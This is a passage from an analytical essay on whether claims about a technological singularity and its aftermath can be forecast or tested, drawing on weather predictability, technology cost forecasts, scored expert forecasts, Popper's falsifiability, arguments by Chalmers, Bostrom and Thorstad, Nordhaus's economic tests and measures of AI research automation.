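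Scientists still disagree about the limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model is its use of equations for a two-dimensional fluid. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large-scale weather pattern may often limit forecasts before errors from the smallest scales do. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the finite limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid motion. There is some experimental support, since *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) examines measurements of a real turbulent flow and identifies the stages of error growth that Lorenz expected.

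Vonich and Hakim (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from 732 start times in 2020. Each time, they compared its forecast with the actual weather and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 forecasts with longer adjustments, some skill lasted 33 days.

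Nobody can forecast this way, because the adjustments require knowing the outcome. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, which means many of the adjustments were probably making up for GraphCast's faults. Palmer also describes an experiment in which Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, the process Lorenz thought would impose the limit. The two-week figure is therefore less certain than it appears in textbooks, but nobody has yet beaten it by much with a real forecast of daily weather.

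How far ahead weather can be forecast depends on the size of the pattern. In Lorenz's 1969 model, the limit was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for large weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Beyond those limits, meteorologists can still use decades of climate records to predict, for example, that January in Chicago will be colder than July. A forecaster of the world after a singularity would have no such records.

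Lorenz's result would matter for forecasting a singularity if small, fast events in human affairs also quickly upset predictions about large, slow ones, but nobody has shown that they do. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guaranteeing that predictability eventually decays does not give the rate of decay, so somebody has to measure it for each subject.

### The cost of technology

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond measured whether forecasts of technology costs get worse as change speeds up. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar modules and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

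Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock of typical size K. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage of materials makes a product expensive one year, the forecast cost keeps falling from its new level instead of dropping back to the old trend line.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be in some past year. They estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes, then forecast the later years for which they had data. They did this for every possible starting year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error in units of K² should be

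(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the lead time in years and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term τ comes from the accumulated shocks. The term τ²/m comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead the forecaster extends it. When m is 5, the typical error, which is the square root of this quantity, is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year.

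The actual errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but they were larger. Farmer and Lafond got a good fit by allowing each shock to resemble the one before it. They then applied this version to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the 33 yearly changes they used to estimate the trend, the cost fell by about 10% a year, with a typical shock of about 15%. These values give the following forecasts, in 2013 dollars.

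| Year | Middle forecast | 95% range | Chance of being cheaper than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 | 74% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 86% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 92% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 95% |

By 2030, the top of the forecast range for solar module prices is about sixty times the bottom, so the forecast gives little information about the exact price. But the forecaster becomes more confident that modules will be cheaper than in 2013, because the expected fall in price grows faster than the uncertainty. A forecast can therefore get worse on one question and better on another as the lead time increases. The range widens steadily, and the error doesn't suddenly jump in any year.

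This smoothness is partly an assumption, because a random walk with a constant trend can't produce a wall. The better evidence is that the real errors followed the same pattern for 20 years, even though some technologies had sharp changes of trend. But Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

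In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. In one of their fits, K is proportional to the rate of improvement raised to the power 0.72, so a technology that improves twice as fast has shocks about 65% larger. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance, but suggested that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

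Some of the increase would occur even if fast technologies were just slow ones sped up. If two years of change happened in one, the trend would double, but the typical shock would grow by only about 41% (a factor of √2) because random shocks partly cancel. The actual increase is 65%, so fast technologies are somewhat harder to predict than sped-up slow ones would be.

As change speeds up, forecasts get worse over a fixed number of years, but only slightly worse over a fixed amount of progress. A technology that improves twice as fast takes half as long to halve its cost, so its shocks have half as long to accumulate. When each technology has halved its cost, the faster one's typical error is only about 16% larger, leaving aside mistakes in estimating the trend. This compares different technologies, and a single technology that speeds up might behave differently.

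### Forecasts decades ahead

Forecasts of costs are easy to score because costs are numbers, but most famous long-range forecasts are harder to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked into old forecasts and found that they were often too imprecise to judge. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if the relevant statistics are unreliable by the time it comes due.

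How accurate Kurzweil's predictions appear depends heavily on who grades them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains separate lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 himself and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, for a combined 86%.

*Assessing Kurzweil* describes how the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. The volunteers judged about as many statements right as wrong and could not decide on slightly more than a tenth. The post with Armstrong's results calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

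In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements on a five-point scale. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. One false prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images so realistic that people could mistake them for someone in the room.

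The share of right or mostly right answers fell from nearly half at ten years to about a quarter at twenty. Since both lists come from the same author and the same book, this is reasonable evidence that his forecasts got worse with lead time. But the 2019 predictions were also bolder, which would have lowered the score even if he were equally good at forecasting ten and twenty years ahead. Most of these predictions also describe one possibility out of many, so getting a quarter of them right is not worse than chance.

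The grades also don't distinguish a prediction that came true in 2022 from one that will never come true. A reader could correct for Kurzweil's optimism by adding a few years to his dates, but only if most of the failed predictions were just late. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether he was more confident about the predictions that succeeded.

A better test uses probability forecasts made at several lead times. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions would break away.

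The main score was the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
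| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in score per year of lead time | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear weapons clearly forecast better than well-educated generalists, but experts on borders did not. Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, and change was also more common for borders. Part of the difference comes from the scoring method, since the Brier score tends to be higher for events that are neither very rare nor very common.

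Even at 25 years the forecasters had not reached their prediction horizon. On questions about borders they scored about 0.15, where lower is better. Someone who knew in advance that 9 of the 40 possible changes would happen, and so gave each a probability of 22.5%, would have scored about 0.17. Nobody could have known that number in 1997, so the forecasters did well to beat that score.

This is much better than chance, but Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about what it proves. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The results refute the claim that nobody can foresee anything in politics 25 years ahead, but they don't show how far ahead people can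 foresee subjects that change quickly.

### Forecasts of AI

AI's rapid change provides a harder test of forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. Among other things, they predicted AI systems' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. When the institute checked four of these questions in 2025, the experts had on average given a probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%.

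The largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached a gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this a 8.6% chance of happening by 2025 and the superforecasters 2.3%, for Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on its newer panel still seemed to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks.

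Other forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of change. The scenario *AI 2027* makes many numerical predictions for specific dates. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places one year after its starting point would arrive after about eighteen months.

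The gap arose partly because the forecasters had misjudged the present. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had overestimated how much AI tools were already speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study that found the tools slowed experienced developers down. It also said that AI companies' revenue had been higher than the scenario predicted.

The authors assigned the 65% grade themselves, and it applies to their scenario more than to a probability forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Events can fall behind the scenario and still be consistent with its authors' probabilities if they had allowed for slower progress.

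Kokotajlo's earlier forecast went wrong in the opposite direction. In 2021 he described how he expected AI to develop up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of his co-authors, praises that forecast highly but lists some mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected more AI-generated propaganda than there was.

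Forecasters looking only a year ahead also overestimated progress, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts about benchmarks than those who expected it later. Some public predictions were far off. *2025 in AI predictions* records someone giving a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, but none did.

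These mistakes are evidence of bias, which is different from a loss of skill. Forecasts whose errors all point the same way may still contain a lot of information, just as a clock that is always ten minutes slow is useful to anyone who knows about the error. At a prediction horizon, no correction would make forecasts better than guesses, even if they were right on average.

AI forecasters do not seem to have reached that point. *AI 2027* predicted rapid progress, and actual progress was about two-thirds of what it predicted. A forecast of no change would have been much further off. A forecast that extended the trends of earlier years would be harder to beat, much as the known rate of border changes was for Tetlock's forecasters.

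But the bias has not been constant. Someone who noticed how badly the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI and moved every date earlier to compensate could easily have overshot in 2025. A bias that changes direction is harder to correct than a constant one, and if it changed often enough, it would have the same effect as random error. There are too few scored forecasts so far to tell how often it changes.

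Forecasts on the site Metaculus shifted similarly. In late 2022 its users' median date for the first general AI system was about 2040, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. No system had met the question's criteria by then, so the forecasts could not yet be scored. A large revision toward earlier dates suggests that the earlier forecasters had put too little weight on fast progress, but new information can also justify one. A date that kept moving the same way year after year would be stronger evidence of bias, because forecasters who noticed the pattern should already have allowed for it.

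### Before and after the supposed point

To test the argument from speed properly, researchers would have to ask forecasters the same questions about AI every year and check whether their one-year forecasts were getting worse. That is hard because AI systems keep becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR can no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so nobody could tell whether a forecast of 40 hours or one of 80 was closer. The forecasts from 2022 to 2026 cover different questions and lead times, so they don't show whether forecasts about AI are getting worse.

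Past forecasts also can't show whether forecasting becomes impossible once smarter-than-human minds arrive, because people still made most of the important decisions when those forecasts came due. If Vinge is right, forecasts should keep working more or less as usual until such minds take over those decisions. Both he and Hanson would expect error to rise gradually before that point, so such a rise can't settle which of them is right about the world afterwards.

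Tetlock and colleagues' question about nuclear war shows how little a good forecasting record can reveal about a sudden break. In 1997 their proliferation experts gave an average probability of 5% to a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. The researchers then calculated scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war in those ten years, using a logarithmic rule that heavily penalises giving a low probability to something that happens. In that history the experts did worse, scoring 3.21 against the others' 2.63, where lower is better.

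## Whether the claims can be tested

Some sceptics complain that nothing could ever show forecasts of a singularity to be wrong. Popper proposed in the 1930s that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some possible observation. As a young man in Vienna, he had noticed that followers of Marx and Freud could explain any event once it had happened. Einstein, by contrast, had predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 could have found that he was wrong.

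No observation can refute the claim that a singularity will come some day, because the claim gives no date. If none has come by 2030, or by 2300, a believer can still expect one later. Similarly, no number of white swans can refute the claim that there is a black swan somewhere.

Most people who write about the singularity claim more than this, but sceptics can point to habits that, used together, would protect even the fuller claims from evidence whatever happens. Because the word has so many meanings, someone whose date for superintelligence turns out wrong can say they only meant fast change. Johansen and Sornette treated both faster and slower growth as signs of the same approaching date. Others say that nobody inside a singularity can see it. A reader commenting on a critical article in IEEE Spectrum wrote that the pocket calculator, the web and even new glues had each caused a singularity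 in his lifetime. And if the world after a singularity is unknowable, nothing that happens in it can prove anyone wrong.

A sceptic's claim can be falsifiable and still be wrong, however. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum asked several well-known technologists about the singularity. In Andy Ross's abridgement of the magazine's report, Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, accepts that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves but says a runaway growth in intelligence will never happen. A single case of runaway growth would refute his claim, while nothing could refute a believer's claim that it will happen some day. The believer could still be right, because Popper accepted that an unfalsifiable statement can be meaningful and true.

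### Faith, pseudoscience and weak evidence

In *Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles, noting that both concern momentous, distant events the believer has not seen. They looked for an argument from reasoning or evidence that could justify belief in the singularity and found none. They concluded that believers rely on faith, but not that the singularity won't happen. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci has made the harsher charge of pseudoscience, mainly against Kurzweil. The science journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision in the IEEE Spectrum report.

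In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) replied to people who called the singularity a "Rapture of the Nerds". One route he considered likely was "Digital Gaia", in which tiny networked computers fill every object. He thought this looked more like animism than the end of the world, and said that anyone could find religious analogies in all directions. This seems a fair reply. A resemblance to religion may explain why people find an idea attractive, but it doesn't make an event impossible to forecast, just as the flood in Genesis doesn't prevent hydrologists from forecasting floods.

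The comment about glues was a reply to *Singular Simplicity* (2008), in which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann accused believers of sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking and irresponsibility. He doubted that progress had sped up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. Another reader replied with a list of well over a hundred innovations since about 1957. Neither list is strong evidence of whether progress has sped up, because each man chose his own inventions, as the compilers of Kurzweil's milestones did.

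Nordmann's point about Moore's law is better. The semiconductor industry adopted the law as its road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it, so the law partly caused the progress it predicted. There is no reason to expect the same curve in a field without such a plan. His example was devices that let people send signals directly from the brain to a computer. Their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts expected them to match speech by 2020. In 2023, a research implant at Stanford still reached only about 62 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 160. Nordmann was right that the extrapolation was bad, but it was testable.

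Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a different charge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. His target is the further claim that their intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He thinks this claim is implausible enough to need very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to doubt that growth would last:

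- Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the program runs at most ten times as fast.
- Resources and physics set limits. The smallest parts of the best transistors are only about ten atoms across.
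- Computing power has grown exponentially, but performance in chess, Go and weather prediction has improved only linearly.

These reasons concern the mechanism that Good proposed, which Nordmann's example of his grandmother does not. They are also hard to reconcile with the charge of pseudoscience, because a claim is testable if there is evidence against it, as Thorstad says there is here.

### Premises that people can dispute

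The best-known reply to the charge of faith is an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2010, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. It has three premises:

1. People will build human-level AI before long.
2. If they do, AI above the human level will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, AI far above the human level will follow soon after that.

By "far above" he meant at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and attached the condition "absent defeaters" to all three, so that a war or a ban would not refute them. With so much time and such a broad condition, no observation this century is likely to refute his conclusion outright. Critics can still challenge each premise separately. For example, a finding that brains do something no computer can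 imitate would weaken the first.

Thorstad argues against the third claim. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis that a system 10% more intelligent can design a successor at least another 10% more intelligent. If every step adds 10%, intelligence doubles in about seven steps and grows a thousandfold in about seventy-three. If each gain is instead nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never exceeds about 2.65 times its starting level, although the first few gains look almost the same in both cases.

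As evidence, Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing's abilities were only a little greater than an average person's, but he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so intelligence is not the same as the ability to design intelligent systems. I think he is right that this example can't support a claim about dozens of later steps.

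Thorstad also criticises the formula in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does its own research, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence I, and suppose recalcitrance is proportional to I^p. Then, for some constant c,

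dI/dt = c·I^(1−p)

If p is zero, growth is exponential. If p is negative, further progress gets easier and growth is hyperbolic. If p is positive, growth is slower than exponential. Bostrom set p to −1, and in his model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. He cited Moore's law in support of this value, assuming that chips had improved exponentially with roughly constant effort.

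Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. Economists estimate that doubling the capacity of a chip took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But at one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold in that period, so the effort for each extra *unit* of capacity, which is what Bostrom's formula uses, fell by a factor of about 165,000. That gives a p of roughly −0.8, so growth would still be hyperbolic if intelligence were the same thing as chip capacity.

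Thorstad's better objection is that growth in transistor counts is a poor measure of growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence rose only linearly while research effort rose eighteenfold, p is positive and there is no explosion.

However, whether intelligence rose linearly depends on the measure. Thorstad cites a linear trend in Elo ratings, but every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially. A year later, METR published its time horizon, which has grown exponentially since 2019, though critics doubt how much it shows about ordinary work. A test of the feedback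 should therefore avoid units of intelligence and measure how long each advance takes.

### What would count against each claim

The claims about a singularity differ widely in how far anyone can test them.

| Claim | What would count against it | When people could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity will come some day | Nothing | Only if it comes |
| It will come by a stated date | The date passes without it | On the date, if they agreed beforehand on what counts |
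| AI research will become a self-sustaining feedback | Machines do nearly all the research, and each advance still takes longer than the last | Once machines do nearly all the research |
| Economic growth will keep accelerating | Machines replace most labour, and growth still levels off | Mostly afterwards, with some signs beforehand |
| The aftermath is unknowable | Forecasts made beforehand turn out clearly better than guesses | Only afterwards |

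A claim of the second kind has already failed once, when von Foerster's date passed in November 2026.

### Vinge's dates and signs

Vinge's forecast is easier to test than those of most of his admirers. In 1993 he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He then recalled the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be postponed indefinitely, so Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

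Vinge kept to these dates. In the 2008 report he stood by 2030, and in 2010 he told friends that he still expected a singularity within the same years. By then he defined it as the creation of beings who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. No AI system had surpassed humans in all these ways by late 2026, when METR still found weaknesses in work that requires judgment. Vinge died in 2024, so he cannot revise the forecast.

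Vinge's forecast has two loopholes. He called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, so a nuclear war would not refute him. This exception is reasonable because people can usually tell whether a nuclear war has happened. The second loophole is more troublesome, because he listed several routes besides AI. In one, humanity and its networks together become a superhuman being, and he admitted that this route would leave the most room to argue about whether anything had happened. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* also describes a "soft takeoff", a transition over several years whose beginning and end might be debatable. By his date, it should be clear whether a machine outdoes people at everything, but harder to tell whether a gradual change in what people and networks can do together counts as the singularity.

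Even before 2030, years that pass without the event can count against the forecast without refuting it. Suppose someone in 1993 read "surprised" to mean a 90% chance that the event would come in the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, spread evenly, and a 10% chance that it would come later or never. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed without it. The remaining four had 0.9 × 4/26, or about 14%, of the original probability, compared with 10% for later or never, so the chance of an arrival by 2030 is now 14/24, or about 58%. If half of the 90% had been on the last four years, the chance would have fallen only to about 82%. These figures leave out everything people have learned about AI since 1993, which would raise them again.

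Vinge also described an early sign that his forecast was failing. In 1993 he thought that if brain cells did far more computing than most people believed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did level off at about that time, but mainly because faster chips overheated, and the number of transistors kept rising.

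The fullest list is in Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), which imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software. Big software projects fail so badly that their backers have to abandon them. Demand for faster hardware then falls because nothing can use it properly. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics would allow more progress. Simple, regular parts such as data storage keep improving longest, which Vinge had also suggested in his *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005). In 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes are still asking where the singularity is.

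AI companies in 2026 want more chips than manufacturers can easily supply, and their own systems write much of their code. This is evidence against the particular failure Vinge described, but it is weaker evidence for a singularity, which could fail to happen for other reasons. For example, Thorstad's bottlenecks would prevent runaway growth even if software were useful and demand for chips were high.

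The signs of success that Vinge listed in 1993 are even less decisive. A sign helps to test a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs and ideas to spread ever faster, but both would probably also happen if AI became very useful and then stopped improving.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, first circulated in 2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this better kind. He asked what economic statistics should look like if computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit. Thorstad distinguishes such economic claims from the one he attacks and thinks they deserve serious consideration.

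The answer depends on how easily information technology can replace everything else. A standard formula for output Y makes this clear:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is capital, here mostly computers, and L is labour. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one can replace the other. In this example, K and L both start at 1, so output is 1. K then rises to 100 while L stays at 1.

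| | σ = 2 (easy to replace) | σ = ½ (hard to replace) |
|---|---|---|
| Output afterwards | 30 | 1.98 |
| Highest possible output | no limit | 2 |
| Capital's share of income | rises from 50% to 91% | falls from 50% to 1% |

When σ is below 1, workers become the bottleneck and extra computers are almost worthless. When it is above 1, growth depends more and more on the part of the economy that improves fastest, so it speeds up. Nobody has to wait for the explosion to learn which case applies, because the two leave different traces in the statistics. Nordhaus looked for several of them, mainly in American data:

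1. *Consumer spending.* If people readily replace other goods with information goods, they should spend a growing share of their money on them as prices fall. Nordhaus did not find this pattern.
2. *Productivity.* Its growth should speed up. It had slowed down.
3. *Capital's share of income.* It should rise, and it had been rising since about 2000.
4. *Capital compared with output.* This ratio should rise faster and faster. It had not.
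5. *Information capital.* Computers and software should make up a growing part of all capital. They did, but the share was rising slowly.

Most of Nordhaus's tests counted against a singularity, and he concluded that it was not near. Even the trends that favoured one were so slow that he put any singularity many decades away.

Nordhaus's tests are the closest thing to a Popperian test that anyone has carried out, but they test only whether a singularity is near. The economy could fail them in 2015 and still reach a singularity in 2045. Passing them wouldn't prove much either, because capital's share of income can rise for other reasons, such as weaker competition between companies. Nordhaus's data also end before companies began to spend heavily on generative AI. World output was still growing at only about 3% a year in the mid-2020s, so the result of the productivity test would probably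 be the same with newer data. The result for information capital is the most likely to change, because of the data centres that companies have built since.

If the change came as quickly as Vinge thought possible, productivity statistics would arrive too late to help, because governments publish them months after the event and then revise them for years.

### Measuring the feedback in AI research

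Good's mechanism would show up in research laboratories before it showed up in national accounts. It can also be tested without a unit of intelligence. Suppose each advance makes research s times as fast, and the next advance needs d times as much research. The next advance then takes d/s times as long as the last one. If s is larger than d, the advances come faster and faster without extra people. If s is smaller, they slow down, and the feedback dies away unless companies keep hiring researchers or buying computers.

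Chip research gives a rough idea of d. Effort rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If AI research were like chip research, each doubling in ability would have to speed up the work by more than 14% for the process to run away. That speed-up would have to apply to the whole process, including experiments that take weeks to run and factories that take years to build.

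Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. AI tools can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, because an explosion requires s to exceed d, not merely 1. The estimate describes systems that do part of the research, while Good's claim is about machines that can do all of it. A similar result would count heavily against his claim only if it came from a laboratory where machines did nearly all the work.

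Anthropic has published an index of how much of its own research is automated. By its count, its Claude models "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else went at the old pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

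Anthropic's yardstick of a sustained twofold acceleration is more useful because it concerns speed. By the same simple reasoning, AI would have to reduce the time for half of the work to nothing, or make all of it twice as fast. If METR's time horizon were doubling every four months, a twofold acceleration would make it double every two months, so it would grow 64-fold in a year instead of eightfold. The change would be obvious on a chart if METR could still measure such long horizons reliably. Observers would then have to show that AI had caused it, since companies also speed up progress by spending more on computers.

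Good's argument requires the acceleration to keep increasing, from twofold to fourfold and beyond, with roughly the same number of people, so even a twofold acceleration would not establish an intelligence explosion. A factory that installs better machines once may work twice as fast from then on without speeding up further.

Naam, who criticised METR's chart, sees no explosion so far. He reads AI systems' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as roughly flat. OpenAI's figures show more improvement on some tasks, but he is right that steady improvement is not the same as feedback. Agents could get better every month because people work hard on them, which is how most technologies improve.

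People on both sides could say now what evidence would count against their view, without first settling what intelligence is. A believer might agree that an explosion from software alone was unlikely if AI systems had led 90% of the research for two years and the pace of research had not doubled. A sceptic might agree that if the pace doubled twice without a matching rise in staff or spending, this would refute the claim that harder problems always cancel the gains.

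### The unknowable aftermath

Vinge never offered a comparable test for the world after the singularity. In 2007 he called events in that world "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". In 2010 he asked whether people had learned any more about it since 1993 and answered no, though he thought they might have learned something about the period leading up to the singularity.

The claim that the aftermath of a singularity is unknowable is about what people can know, not about what will happen. Similarly, it is true that nobody can know next week's lottery numbers, and saying so doesn't predict any of them. Some critics say the claim refutes itself by describing what it calls unknowable, but that simple version of the objection fails.

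Vinge said the world after the singularity would be beyond our understanding because its most powerful inhabitants would be more intelligent than we are. But this reason is itself a claim about that world, and an important one. If nobody could know anything about that world, nobody could know this either. A defender can consistently claim that we know only this and what follows from it. The claim is then no longer absolute, and critics can ask what else follows.

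Vinge went much further. In the 2010 notes where he said we know no more about the aftermath, he suggested that the beings living then should welcome ordinary humans, because disasters can happen to anybody and humans are "the all-purpose backup". In 1993 he had expected that world to have plenty of uses for machines of human ability. Both guesses about what superhuman minds would find useful rest on the same sort of reasoning as Bostrom's list of shared goals.

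Registered predictions could in principle test the claim that the world after a singularity is totally unknowable. Forecasters would write down probabilities for many questions about the world twenty years after a singularity, such as whether more than a billion biological humans are alive, or whether the machines use more energy than all of humanity does now. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a singularity and on what an uninformed guess would be for each question, and someone would score the answers after the twenty years had passed. On forty independent yes-or-no questions, someone guessing by coin toss would get thirty or more right only about once in a thousand tries, so a score that high would be strong evidence against the claim.

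The questions would not be independent, though. If humans died out, dozens of answers would change together, and a forecaster who had guessed that one event correctly would appear very skilled. Forty questions could therefore test skill little better than one. There is also only one future to score, and in some of the outcomes people most want to know about, no one would be left to score the forecasts, or no one who cared about the results.

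A poor score would also be hard to interpret. Forecasters might do no better than chance because the aftermath is unknowable, or because they were bad at forecasting it. A good score would refute the claim that nothing can be known, but Vinge's defenders could still say that the questions covered only the parts of that world a present-day person can imagine. Testing the rest of the claim would require questions about things nobody yet has the concepts for, and nobody can write those questions now.
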